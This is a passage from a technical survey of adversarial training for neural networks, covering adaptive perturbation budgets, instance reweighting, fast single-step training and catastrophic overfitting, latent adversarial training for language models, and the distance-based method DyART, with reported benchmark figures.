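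A large budget can also reduce robustness to small perturbations. Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *CAT*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network twice, with l∞ budgets of 0.01 and 0.03, and tested both at 0.01. Both were robust on more than 99% of the training images. On test images, robust accuracy was 69.8% for the network trained at 0.01 and 66.0% for the one trained at 0.03.

MMA gives each image a perturbation budget close to its distance from the decision boundary, but it has to search for a boundary point to do so. Methods that need less computation use information that PGD training already produces, such as whether the attack succeeded, how many steps it took and how confident the network was. Some of these methods give fragile images weaker perturbations. Others instead give fragile images more weight in the loss, so that those images influence training more.

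### Budgets that follow the attack

Balaji and colleagues store a budget εᵢ for each image and adjust it on every pass through the data, using a small step γ:

- If the network withstands PGD at εᵢ + γ, the proposed budget is εᵢ + γ.
- If it fails there but withstands PGD at εᵢ, the proposed budget is εᵢ.
- If it fails at both, the proposed budget is εᵢ − γ.

The new budget is a weighted average of the old one and the proposal. With equal weights and γ = 1/255, a budget of 6/255 rises to 6.5/255, stays the same or falls to 5.5/255. The budget therefore settles near the length at which PGD begins to succeed. As printed, the algorithm runs PGD two or three times per image, including the run that produces the training example.

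An untrained network gets most images wrong, which would quickly shrink the budgets, so the first ten or so passes use the same budget for every image. The table compares the resulting networks with ordinary PGD training at 8/255:

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, fixed → adaptive | Accuracy under 1,000-step PGD, fixed → adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.2% → 87.3% | 42.4% → 41.2% |
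| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 86.9% → 91.3% | 44.8% → 46.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.1% → 63.9% | 19.9% → 17.1% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 59.6% → 68.8% | 25.5% → 24.4% |

A smaller fixed budget would also raise clean accuracy, so Balaji and colleagues trained networks at every fixed budget from 1/255 to 8/255. The adaptive networks had a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of them. But the second row is less favourable than it looks, because when the perturbations came from a separately trained copy of the network, accuracy was 58.2% with adaptive budgets, compared with 62.8% with the fixed budget.

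On ImageNet, the adaptive method was less robust to large perturbations than training with a fixed budget of 16/255. Compared with a ResNet-50 trained at that fixed budget, clean accuracy rose from 51.0% to 62.7% and accuracy at 8/255 from 49.1% to 54.6%, but accuracy at 16/255 fell from 35.8% to 22.7%. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that this kind of rule gives hard training images smaller budgets. The network then fits them less closely, which limits robust overfitting.

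Customised adversarial training (CAT), from Cheng and colleagues, starts each image's perturbation budget εᵢ at zero. It attacks the image at εᵢ + η, with η = 0.005, and raises the budget by η only if the attack fails. An image has to withstand seven attacks to reach the cap of 8/255. The same attack supplies the training example, so the rule adds almost no computation. But the budget never shrinks, even if a later update brings the boundary closer.

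CAT also softens the labels. At the decision boundary between two classes, a perfect classifier should give each a probability of one half, so Cheng and colleagues argue that a classifier shouldn't be trained to be fully confident on a strongly perturbed image. CAT moves a share 10εᵢ of the label from the true class to a random mixture of all the classes. When εᵢ is 8/255, that share is 31%, and with ten classes the true class ends up with 72% of the label on average, including its part of the mixture.

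On a CIFAR-10 WideResNet, CAT reached 93.5% clean accuracy and 73.4% under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The second figure is hard to believe because it almost equals the best AutoAttack score on RobustBench, which was achieved by a far larger network. Carlini and Wagner's attack already lowered it to 61.9%. A version of CAT that adds the logit gap to the loss kept 71.7% under that attack, but Cheng and colleagues didn't report AutoAttack results for either version. The scores are also weak evidence for adaptive budgets, since in a test on a smaller network neither the budgets nor the softened labels improved robustness much on their own.

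### Stopping at the first error

Friendly adversarial training, introduced in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020), keeps the same budget for every image but stops the attack early. It runs PGD until the network misclassifies the image, takes τ more steps and trains on the result. If the network never misclassifies the image, PGD runs for all its steps. With steps of 2/255 and τ = 0, an image that the network misclassifies after two steps gets a perturbation of at most 4/255.

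Stopping the attack early is meant to avoid what Zhang and colleagues call cross-over mixture, where perturbed images of one class end up among the images of another. They trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the outputs of a late layer. The two classes overlapped heavily after 20 full PGD steps, but much less when the attack stopped at the first error.

A weaker perturbation can still give an upper bound on the robust error, because the cross-entropy is at least ln 2 at any misclassified point, even one close to the decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of this kind and note that it is tighter than one based on the worst-case loss. In practice the bound isn't guaranteed, because PGD can miss errors.

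Increasing τ steadily lowered clean accuracy, but robust accuracy stopped improving after about τ = 2. On a WideResNet, friendly training at 8/255 reached 89.3% clean accuracy and 46.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the network from Mądry and colleagues. Friendly training also worked with larger perturbations, reaching 87.0% and 49.9% when trained at 16/255.

Friendly training seems to lose no robustness in that comparison partly because of robust overfitting. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), by several of the same researchers, compared the two methods again, using five runs of 40-step PGD. The final networks were about equally robust, at 45.8% for friendly training and 46.1% for PGD training. But the best networks saved during training scored 46.1% for friendly training and 51.3% for PGD training. *Probabilistic Margins for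 Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found a smaller difference under AutoAttack. Friendly training scored 47.5% and PGD training 48.5%, with clean accuracies of 89.7% and 87.8%.

### Weights from a count of attack steps

GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training) runs the full attack on every image and changes how much each image counts. The argument for reweighting is that even large networks can't fit all their adversarial examples. As training proceeds, more images withstand the attack, until they outnumber the fragile ones in each update.

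As its indicator of distance, GAIRAT counts the PGD steps, κ, that an image withstands before the network makes an error. A misclassified image has κ = 0, and one that withstands all K steps has κ = K. The weight is

w = ½·[1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))]

divided by the sum of the weights in the batch. A large λ makes the weights nearly equal. With λ = 0 and K = 10, the weight before this division is 0.98 at κ = 3, 0.5 at κ = 5, 0.02 at κ = 7 and 0.00005 at κ = 10. An image that is already wrong thus counts about 22,000 times as much as one that PGD can't break. The weights are all equal during the first 30 of 100 passes, because the counts mean little before the network has learned to classify.

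GAIRAT raised a WideResNet's accuracy under the five PGD runs from 51.3% to 55.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.9% to 85.8%. Combined with friendly training, it reached 53.5% under PGD and 88.6% on clean data. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* acknowledges that the method doesn't perform equally well against all attacks.

Wang and colleagues object that the count depends on the path the attack takes. For one image, ordinary PGD stopped making progress after about 14 steps and hadn't caused an error after 50, so the count was 50. A version of PGD with momentum and better step sizes caused an error on the same image at the fifteenth step, so the count was 14.

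They also object that the count can take only a few values, and that the highest value covers both safe images and some that are still at risk. The usual settings make this worse. With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, PGD can reach the edge of the budget in four steps, so an error at the ninth step may need no larger a perturbation than one at the fourth. Images at distances of 9/255 and 30/255 from the decision boundary both get the maximum count.

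If PGD misses an error, GAIRAT gives the image almost no weight in training, so the error is likely to remain.

### Weights from class probabilities

Wang and colleagues replace the count with the probabilistic margin, which is the true class's probability minus the highest other probability:

m = p_y − max over k ≠ y of p_k

It ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero at the decision boundary. Their method, MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning), gives each image the weight

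w = 1 / (1 + e^(a(m − b)))

and rescales the weights so that they average 1. The constant b sets the margin at which the weight is one half, and a sets how sharply it falls. MAIL can compute m on the clean image or on the perturbed one. The second worked slightly better, so Wang and colleagues used it in their main tests.

With PGD training, they set a = 10 and b = −0.5. A perturbed image then has a weight of 0.98 at a margin of −0.9, 0.5 at −0.5 and only 0.007 at the boundary, so training concentrates on images that the model confidently misclassifies. With TRADES, they set a = 2 and b = 0, which gives weights of 0.73 at a margin of −0.5 and 0.27 at 0.5. These weights apply only to the divergence term, so every clean image keeps its full weight.

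The margin changes continuously, and on a clean image it doesn't depend on an attack. On a perturbed image it depends on where PGD ends, so if PGD gets stuck at a harmless point, MAIL too treats the image as safe.

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method and averaged five runs:

| Training | Clean | 100-step PGD | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, equal weights | 84.9% | 48.9% | 51.6% |
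| GAIRAT | 83.2% | 54.8% | 39.9% |
| MAIL with PGD training | 84.5% | 55.3% | 48.9% |
| TRADES, equal weights | 84.0% | 52.7% | 52.3% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 81.8% | 53.7% | 52.9% |

Adding weights to PGD training made the network about six points more accurate under PGD but less accurate under Carlini and Wagner's attack. Both weighted versions were also less accurate than equal weights under AutoAttack. With TRADES, the weights improved accuracy slightly under both attacks in the table but reduced clean accuracy by two points. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two MAIL versions to the training loss. The much gentler weights used with TRADES could also explain it.

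### Do the indicators track the distance?

Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant changes the probabilities but doesn't move the decision boundary. With two classes and a logit gap of 1, the probabilistic margin is 0.46. Tripling the logits raises it to 0.91. MAIL's weight depends on the size of this margin, so the same image gets a different weight even though its distance to the boundary hasn't changed.

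With more than two classes, rescaling the logits can reverse which of two images looks more fragile. Suppose image A has a logit gap of 1 to a single rival class, and image B has a gap of 1.2 to two tied rivals. Their probabilistic margins are 0.46 and 0.44, so B looks more fragile. Tripling the logits raises the margins to 0.91 and 0.92, so A now looks more fragile.

The scale of the logits can also affect the step count. PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy, which weights each wrong class by its probability. Larger logits concentrate the gradient on the most probable wrong class, so the attack can take a different path. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) found that GAIRAT's apparent robustness drops when the attack rescales the logits.

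Scaling all the logit gaps by the same factor doesn't change their order, but whether that order matches the order of the distances has to be measured. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if, for every pair of inputs, the one with the smaller boundary distance also has the smaller logit gap. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every budget, some threshold on the gap separates the fragile inputs from the robust ones without error.

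Real networks meet the condition only approximately. For ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between gap and distance was 0.75 with PGD training, 0.74 with TRADES and 0.68 with MART. A correlation of 0.75 means that the two measures put 87.5% of image pairs in the same order, if there are no ties. For all 13 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the correlation was between 0.74 and 0.85. The distances were estimated with the FAB attack, but the robust accuracy calculated from them on CIFAR-10 differed from AutoAttack's by only 1.3 points on average.

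The two networks with weak correlations, an MMA network (0.28) and a DyART network (0.43), still had information about the distance in their features. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the distances of 5,000 training images and trained a small network to predict them from the features. With its predictions, the correlation on test images rose to 0.57 for MMA and 0.62 for DyART. A threshold set to catch 95% of the fragile images now wrongly flagged 51% of the robust ones for MMA and 33% for DyART, down from 83% for both.

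These results come from fully trained networks, but the indicators in GAIRAT and MAIL have to work during training. Ngnawé and colleagues also did not test networks trained with either method, and they measured logit gaps rather than step counts or probabilities. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) warns that step counts and differences between class probabilities may not match the true distance, even for images very close to the boundary.

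A later result suggests why a gap at the output can be informative. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) examined 84 trained networks and found that the images whose predicted class flipped under perturbation mostly had small margins. In the convolutional networks, how far the logits moved was almost uncorrelated with the margin. If perturbations move the logits of fragile and safe images about equally far, the size of the margin largely determines which predictions flip. But the study didn't measure the shortest successful perturbation, so it doesn't show that margins track the boundary distance.

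### When the distance grows too much

Giving fragile images more weight assumes that the decision boundary should move farther from them. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training already pushes the boundary unnecessarily far in certain adversarial directions, which lowers clean accuracy. According to *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022), the excess affects more images as the training budget grows, especially images near the boundary, whose perturbed versions end up among the clean images of another class.

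Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds an example beyond the budget with a label that is usually wrong. The attack first finds a perturbation δ for the current network. The helper example is x + 2δ, and its label ỹ is the answer that an ordinary, non-robust network gives at x + δ. In the form that *HALO* (2025) gives, the loss for one image is

L(x, y) + β·KL(p(x), p(x + δ)) + γ·L(x + 2δ, ỹ)

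The first two terms are those of TRADES, and β and γ are constants. Suppose the image is a cat, δ has an l∞ length of 8/255 and the ordinary network classifies x + δ as "dog". The divergence term pushes the prediction towards "cat" at 8/255, while the helper term pushes it towards "dog" at 16/255 in the same direction. Together they encourage a boundary between the two lengths, without anyone measuring the distance. If the ordinary network still classifies x + δ as "cat", the helper keeps the correct label and doesn't pull the boundary closer.

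Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report a notable gain in clean accuracy without a loss of robustness. Ngnawé and colleagues tested the pair's CIFAR-100 network and found 61.5% clean accuracy and 28.9% robust accuracy at 8/255. Another network of the same design had 56.9% clean and 28.5% robust accuracy, although other differences in training may have contributed to the gap. Both networks had a correlation of 0.85 between logit gap and distance, the highest in the comparison.

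## How much attack search does training need?

Most of the methods described so far run a multi-step attack on each training image before using it to update the weights. Each attack step takes one gradient computation, which is a forward and a backward pass through the network. The weight update takes one more, so training with a K-step attack needs K + 1 gradient computations per image, where ordinary training needs one. Thirty epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images take 1.5 million gradient computations in ordinary training and 16.5 million with ten-step PGD.

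Later methods reduce this computation by reusing gradients or shortening the attack. But training against a weak attack can fail to make the network robust. When Mądry and colleagues trained on single-step perturbations, the resulting network had no accuracy under PGD.

### Reusing the backward pass

A backward pass works from the output towards the first layer and produces the gradient for the weights on the way. Going back one layer further gives the gradient for the input, which the attack needs. PGD training uses only the input gradient during the attack and only the weight gradient afterwards. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, use both from every backward pass:

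1. Run the network on a batch with the current perturbations and compute both gradients.
2. Use the input gradient to take one attack step, and return the perturbations to the budget.
3. Use the weight gradient to update the network.
4. Repeat this m times on the same batch, then start the next batch from the latest perturbations.

The attack is always one update behind the network, because each step uses the gradient from before the latest weight update. The m repeats would also make training m times as long, so users make fewer passes through the data. With eight repeats and ten passes, each image takes 80 gradient computations, compared with 330 for thirty passes of ten-step PGD training.

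Shafahi and colleagues report that their method gives robustness comparable to PGD training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and trains 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods. On ImageNet, they trained a network to 40% accuracy under PGD in two days on four graphics processors. The method is still in use. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 network designs with it in *Defense That Attacks*.

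### Attack steps in the first layer

A perturbation enters the network only through the first layer. *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses this to make most attack steps cheap. By the chain rule, the input gradient is a product of two factors:

∇_δ L = J(x + δ)ᵀ·q

Here J contains the derivatives of the first layer's outputs with respect to its inputs, and q is the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs. Computing q takes a full forward and backward pass, but computing J involves only the first layer. The method, called YOPO, computes q, holds it constant for n attack steps, and repeats this m times. With m = 5 and n = 3, the attack takes 15 steps but only five full forward and backward passes.

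As δ changes, q becomes outdated. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) bounds the resulting error. One term in the bound shrinks as the total number of steps, mn, increases, while the other grows with (n − 1)², so it quadruples when n rises from 3 to 5. For a fixed number of full gradient computations, adding too many first-layer steps can therefore harm training, and the paper's experiments agreed with this. The proof requires a smooth network, which excludes ReLU units, and a loss with a single peak within the budget.

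If the first layer is linear, as a convolution is, J never changes. All n steps then follow the same gradient, and under l∞ they end at the same place as a single step n times as long. YOPO therefore changes direction only when it recomputes q.

### A single step from a random point

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) reduce the attack to one FGSM step, so each update takes two gradient computations. They start the step at a random point within the perturbation budget. For a budget of 8/255, they recommend a step size of 10/255 and then clip the result to stay within the budget.

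*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) later compared many fast training methods on CIFAR-10, using PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18. Under AutoAttack, single-step training from a random start reached 42.5% accuracy, free training 42.2% and ten-step PGD training 46.2%. Single-step training without the random start scored 0.0%.

The random start doesn't always work. On an ordinary ResNet-18, the same method averaged 14.2% over three runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is what one normal run and two complete failures would give. On a WideResNet, all three runs scored 0.0%.

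### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues call this failure catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to about zero, often within one pass through the data, while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above the accuracy on clean images. They found that starting the attack from zero perturbation, taking too large a step, using some learning-rate schedules and training for longer all make it more likely. To guard against it, they regularly run PGD on a small batch of training images and stop training when accuracy collapses.

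A curved loss can produce this pattern. Let t be the share of the budget that the attack uses in the FGSM direction, and suppose the loss is

L(t) = 0.1 + 4t(1 − t)

The slope at the image is positive, so FGSM goes all the way to t = 1, where the loss is back to 0.1. Halfway there, the loss is 1.1, which is above ln 2, so with two classes the classifier must be wrong at that point. PGD can find the hump by taking smaller steps, but training on the point at t = 1 doesn't penalise it.

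Teymourian and colleagues found such a shape in a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM. Its accuracy was 38% under FGSM steps of 3/255, 91% at 5/255 and 58% at 9/255. Under PGD it was below 0.2% at all three budgets. In a network trained with ten-step PGD, accuracy under FGSM fell steadily from 71% to 64% to 51%.

They call this pattern epsilon overfitting. They attribute it to perturbations with a fixed, fairly large size and little variety, which let the network lower the loss only where those perturbations land. But accuracy in this test was highest at 5/255, not near the training size of 8/255, so the network hadn't simply memorised one size.

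Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it makes the perturbations more diverse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by removing the diversity from ten-step PGD training. Robust accuracy was 50.6% without it and 50.5% with it, so they concluded that diversity isn't crucial. They point out that a random start shortens the perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. With the recommended step on CIFAR-10, the typical l2 length falls from 1.74 to about 1.54. They also show that the random start fails when larger perturbations are allowed.

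Perturbation length can't be the whole explanation either. Teymourian and colleagues also tested N-FGSM, a variant that draws its random start from up to twice the budget and doesn't shorten the final perturbation. Its perturbations are typically about 50% longer than FGSM's, yet the classifier trained on them reached 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

Other work suggests that a random start only delays the collapse. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, found that it moved the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that the network's ability to recover from a collapse is what matters. They removed the random start but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The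 network recovered from several collapses, whereas training with a random start and no PGD failed after about 15,000 batches.

### Keeping the loss nearly linear

If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, one FGSM step would find the worst perturbation. Write g for the input gradient, and let r be the largest difference within the budget between the loss and its linear approximation at the image. The worst loss is then at most

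L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + r

and the loss after a full FGSM step is at least L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ − r. The single step therefore comes within 2r of the worst loss. If r is 0.05, a longer search can raise the loss by at most 0.1.

Local linearity regularisation (LLR) estimates r with a short search and adds it to the training loss. Curvature regularisation (CURE), which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2018, doesn't need a search. It penalises the change in the gradient over a short step of length h in the direction z, which follows the signs of the gradient:

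‖∇_x L(x + hz) − ∇_x L(x)‖²

The change is small if the loss curves little in that direction. A loss can be linear and still rise steeply, so neither r nor the curvature measures robustness by itself. Training also has to keep the loss low, either by reducing it at perturbed images or by limiting its slope.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, was designed for single-step training. It compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random point within the budget, x + η, and adds this penalty to the loss on the single-step perturbation:

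λ·[1 − cos(∇_x L(x), ∇_x L(x + η))]

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For gradients (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6, so the penalty is 0.4λ. Halving a gradient's length without turning it adds nothing to this penalty, but would add to CURE's. With λ = 0.2, GradAlign prevented the collapse on both CIFAR-10 networks where the random start alone had failed. But differentiating the penalty requires second derivatives, and training takes about three times the memory.

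ELLE, a later method, avoids the second derivatives by comparing losses instead of gradients. It picks two random points a and b within the budget and a point c between them, a share s of the way from a to b. The penalty is

[L(c) − (1 − s)·L(a) − s·L(b)]²

which is zero if the loss is linear. For the curved loss above, with a at t = 0, b at t = 1 and c halfway, it is (1.1 − 0.1)² = 1. ELLE still needs about three times the memory, because it runs the network on all three points.

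### Choosing the length of the single step

SORA (second-order adaptive method) doesn't penalise the curvature. It estimates how far one step can go before the loss starts to fall. Let p hold the signs of the gradient g, and let g′ be the gradient after a step of length α in the direction p. Teymourian and colleagues approximate the loss in that direction by a parabola. If it curves downwards, its peak is at

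α* = α / (1 − v), where v = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁

In the hump example, the slope is 4 at the image and 2 after a step of 0.25, so v = 0.5 and α* = 0.5, which is the top of the hump. If v is 1 or more, the parabola has no peak ahead, and the method takes the longest step it allows.

Computing g and g′ takes no extra passes. The attack computes g, and the backward pass for the weight update gives g′ by continuing to the input, as in free training. Since g′ is available too late to change the current perturbation, SORA uses v for the next batch. It keeps a running average in which each new batch has a weight of 5%, and all images in a batch share the same α*.

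The practical rule replaces the α in the formula's numerator with a constant, 0.02, and caps α* at twice the budget. With a budget of 8/255, the step is below the cap only when v is less than about 0.68. At v = 0, the rule gives a step of about 5/255, whatever step produced v. If the step that produced v was 8/255, the parabola peaks at 8/255, so the rule's step is smaller than the theoretical one.

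SORA then draws a separate step between zero and α* for each colour value and adds it to a random start. It keeps the result within legal pixel values but not within the budget. When α* is at its cap, about half of the values change by more than 8/255, and some by nearly 24/255, so the network trains on larger perturbations than the tests allow.

The cosine between g and g′, which Teymourian and colleagues call PertAlign, can also be used to detect a collapse early. In one FGSM training run on CIFAR-10, it began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. GradAlign's cosine changed equally early but takes extra computation. PertAlign responds mainly to changes in the gradient's direction, so it may not detect a gradient that shrinks without turning. The ratio v, which sets the step, reflects changes in both direction and size.

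The table compares PreActResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and PathMNIST, a set of small microscope images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. The budget is 8/255, and each result averages three runs:

| Training | Forward / backward passes per update | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no random start | 2 / 2 | 83.8% | 0.0% | 36.5% | 0.4% |
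| One step, random start | 2 / 2 | 82.6% | 42.5% | 60.3% | 1.0% |
| N-FGSM | 2 / 2 | 79.1% | 44.0% | 74.9% | 1.9% |
| GradAlign | 3 / 2 | 82.4% | 42.5% | 45.7% | 0.8% |
| ELLE | 3 / 2 | 83.7% | 40.6% | 79.8% | 34.6% |
| SORA | 2 / 2 | 79.9% | 43.8% | 84.9% | 35.5% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 3 / 3 | 83.8% | 42.3% | 83.5% | 40.8% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 / 11 | 79.4% | 46.2% | 77.6% | 50.7% |

On CIFAR-10, SORA and N-FGSM were equally robust. SORA's step size stayed at its cap almost throughout, so the adaptive rule had little effect. On PathMNIST, where the step size kept changing, most of the other single-step methods collapsed. But two-step PGD training, which adds just one more attack step, was 5.3 points more robust than SORA, with clean accuracy only 1.4 points lower, and ten-step training was 15.2 points more robust.

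On PathMNIST, SORA reached 45.6% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Accuracy fell to 17.2% without the adaptive step length, but only to 45.4% when every colour value used the same step instead of a random one. Adapting the step length therefore mattered far more than randomising the steps, which weakens the claim that diversity itself prevents the collapse.

SORA's main advantage is that the same settings work on different datasets. Halving N-FGSM's step size raised its PGD accuracy on PathMNIST from 18.8% to 37.1%, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%. ELLE was easier to adjust. Quadrupling its penalty raised its PathMNIST score from 40.5% to 43.1% and lowered its CIFAR-10 score by only 0.8 points. However, ELLE takes about twice as long to train as SORA.

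SORA mostly matches or beats other fast methods, although Teymourian and colleagues say it does so consistently. ELLE was 5.1 points more robust than SORA with another network design on PathMNIST, and N-FGSM was 2.3 points more robust with a WideResNet on Tiny-ImageNet. In a single run on 100 ImageNet classes, SORA reached 57.3% clean accuracy and 18.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.4% and 15.5% for N-FGSM.

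### Perturbing a language model's representations

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. An attacker can replace a token but can't change it by an arbitrarily small amount, so a gradient step doesn't produce valid text. Searching through replacements takes many runs of the model. Open-ended answers also have no single class boundary to measure a distance to, because a harmful answer can take countless forms.

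Latent adversarial training avoids the search over tokens by perturbing the numbers inside the model. Let h be the model's internal representation of the text at some layer. The training loss is

L(h) + λ·max { L(h + δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

The perturbation is continuous, so PGD can search for it within the fixed budget. The budget ε limits how far the perturbation can move the representation h, but replacing a few tokens may move h further. A low loss under this attack therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to changes in the text.

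He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that eight PGD steps take about two-thirds of the computation in this kind of training. To reduce this, they run the attack on a pruned copy of the model, then train the full model with the perturbation it finds. They make the copy by removing 25% of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks, which hold about two-thirds of the model's parameters. They keep the neurons with the largest products of activation and loss gradient, since these affect the loss most. They also save computation when training the full model by learning a small correction to its representations instead of updating every weight.

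They tested the method on models that label film reviews as positive or negative. The attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the end of a review. The table gives the share of attacks that changed a correct answer, with computation in trillions of operations per training step:

| Model | No defence | Full latent training | Pruned attack and small correction | Computation, full → reduced |
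|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 2% | 15% | 167 → 140 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 10% | 26% | 66 → 39 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 14% | 33% | 29 → 20 |

Computation fell by 29.6% on average, but attacks succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. Pruning accounts for only part of each change. On Pythia, with the small correction already in place, pruning cut computation by about 20% and raised the attack's success rate from 26% to 33%. These rates come from at most 100 examples, so the difference is about seven reviews at most.

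Removing more of the model made the perturbations nearly useless for training. With half of the neurons removed, attacks succeeded 89% of the time. The choice of neurons mattered as much as the number, since removing a random 25% led to a success rate of 95%. On a spam-detection task, however, pruning 25% by the product rule lowered the attack success rate from 26% to 8%.

Training on perturbed representations worked poorly on a password-matching task, where the ten added tokens were almost as long as the original text. GCG succeeded 88% of the time after full latent training and 52% after the version that used less computation. Training on real token attacks lowered the success rate to 4%, but on the film reviews it took 5 to 22 times as much computation per step as full latent training. All three tasks had two classes, so a successful attack was easy to define. He and colleagues expect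 their method to save computation on models that write open-ended text too, but they haven't tested whether it makes those models robust.

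## Can the distance be optimised after all, and does it give more robust networks?

DyART (dynamics-aware robust training) uses the full gradient of the distance, including the division by the slope that MMA leaves out. Xu and colleagues designed it after measuring how the decision boundary moves during adversarial training, and they added several safeguards to keep training stable.

### How one update moves the boundary

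Xu and colleagues define the boundary's speed at an image as the rate at which the image's distance changes during an update. If θ′ is the rate at which the update changes the parameters, then

speed = ∇_θ d(x)·θ′

A positive speed means the boundary is moving away from the image. In the linear classifier 3a + 4b − 5, raising the constant at a rate of 1 gives the positive example at (3, 4) a speed of 0.2 and the negative example at (0, 0) a speed of −0.2.

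They measured these speeds for PGD training on CIFAR-10 with an l∞ budget of 8/255. They used two ResNet-18 networks. The first had only ordinary training, and had 85% clean accuracy and no robustness. The second had some adversarial training, and had 75% clean accuracy and 42% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. For each network, they computed one PGD training update from a batch of images, then the speed at every correctly classified image in that batch. They found the boundary points with 100 iterations of FAB and kept only those that passed their quality checks.

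The boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the images less than 8/255 from it in the first network, and 29.4% in the second, even though the update was based on those same images. The images in a batch may have pulled the boundary in different directions, or the budget may have been too large for some of them. The experiment doesn't separate these two possible causes. The percentages also don't show how much distance each image lost.

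### A loss on the distance

DyART adds a cost on the distance to the ordinary cross-entropy L. For a batch of n images, the loss is

(1/n)·Σ over all i of L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/n)·Σ over correct i of h(d(xᵢ))

where the cost h is

h(d) = e^(−αd)/α if d < r₀, and 0 otherwise

The cross-entropy provides the gradient for misclassified images, and training starts with ten passes of cross-entropy alone.

The weight λ is 1,000 on CIFAR-10. It has to be large because distances between images are small. If the logit gap falls from 3 to 0 over a distance of 0.03, its average slope is 100, so the gradient of the distance is the gradient of the gap divided by roughly 100.

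The loss falls as the distance grows, and it falls fastest near zero, so training gives more weight to images close to the boundary. The two images from the discussion of MMA have distances of 1 + 0.3θ for A and 1 − θ for B. Lowering θ adds 1 to B's distance for every 0.3 it takes from A's, so maximising the sum of the distances lowers θ until the network misclassifies A at θ = −3.33. With this loss, α = 1 and no cut-off, A gains weight as the boundary approaches it, and training settles at θ ≈ −0.93, where the distances are 0.72 and 1.93.

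The cut-off r₀ can also protect A. Suppose r₀ is 1.5 and α is close to zero, so both images have almost equal weight. At θ = −0.5, B's distance reaches 1.5 and B drops out of the loss. Only A's gradient is left, and it pushes θ back up, so A's distance stays near 0.85.

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, α was 3 and r₀ was 16/255, or about 0.063. An image just inside the cut-off then has 83% of the weight of one on the boundary. The weighting therefore favours small distances only mildly, and the cut-off distinguishes between images much more sharply.

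### The other safeguards

DyART measures the distance to a smoothed boundary, where the following version of the logit gap is zero:

z_y(x) − (1/β)·ln Σ over k ≠ y of e^(β·z_k(x))

With β = 1, this is the smooth gap that MMA uses. DyART uses β = 5. For ten classes, the smooth gap can differ from the true gap by at most 2.20 with β = 1 and at most 0.44 with β = 5. In the earlier example with nine tied rivals, where the true boundary is 5 units away, raising β from 1 to 5 moves the smoothed boundary from 2.80 to 4.56 units away. The smoothed distance is still a lower bound on the true distance, but a tighter one.

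The search runs 20 iterations of a version of FAB adapted to the smoothed boundary. Xu and colleagues discard a point if its smooth gap isn't close enough to zero, or if too many of the largest changes to the image raise the gap instead of lowering it. About 95% of the points pass both checks.

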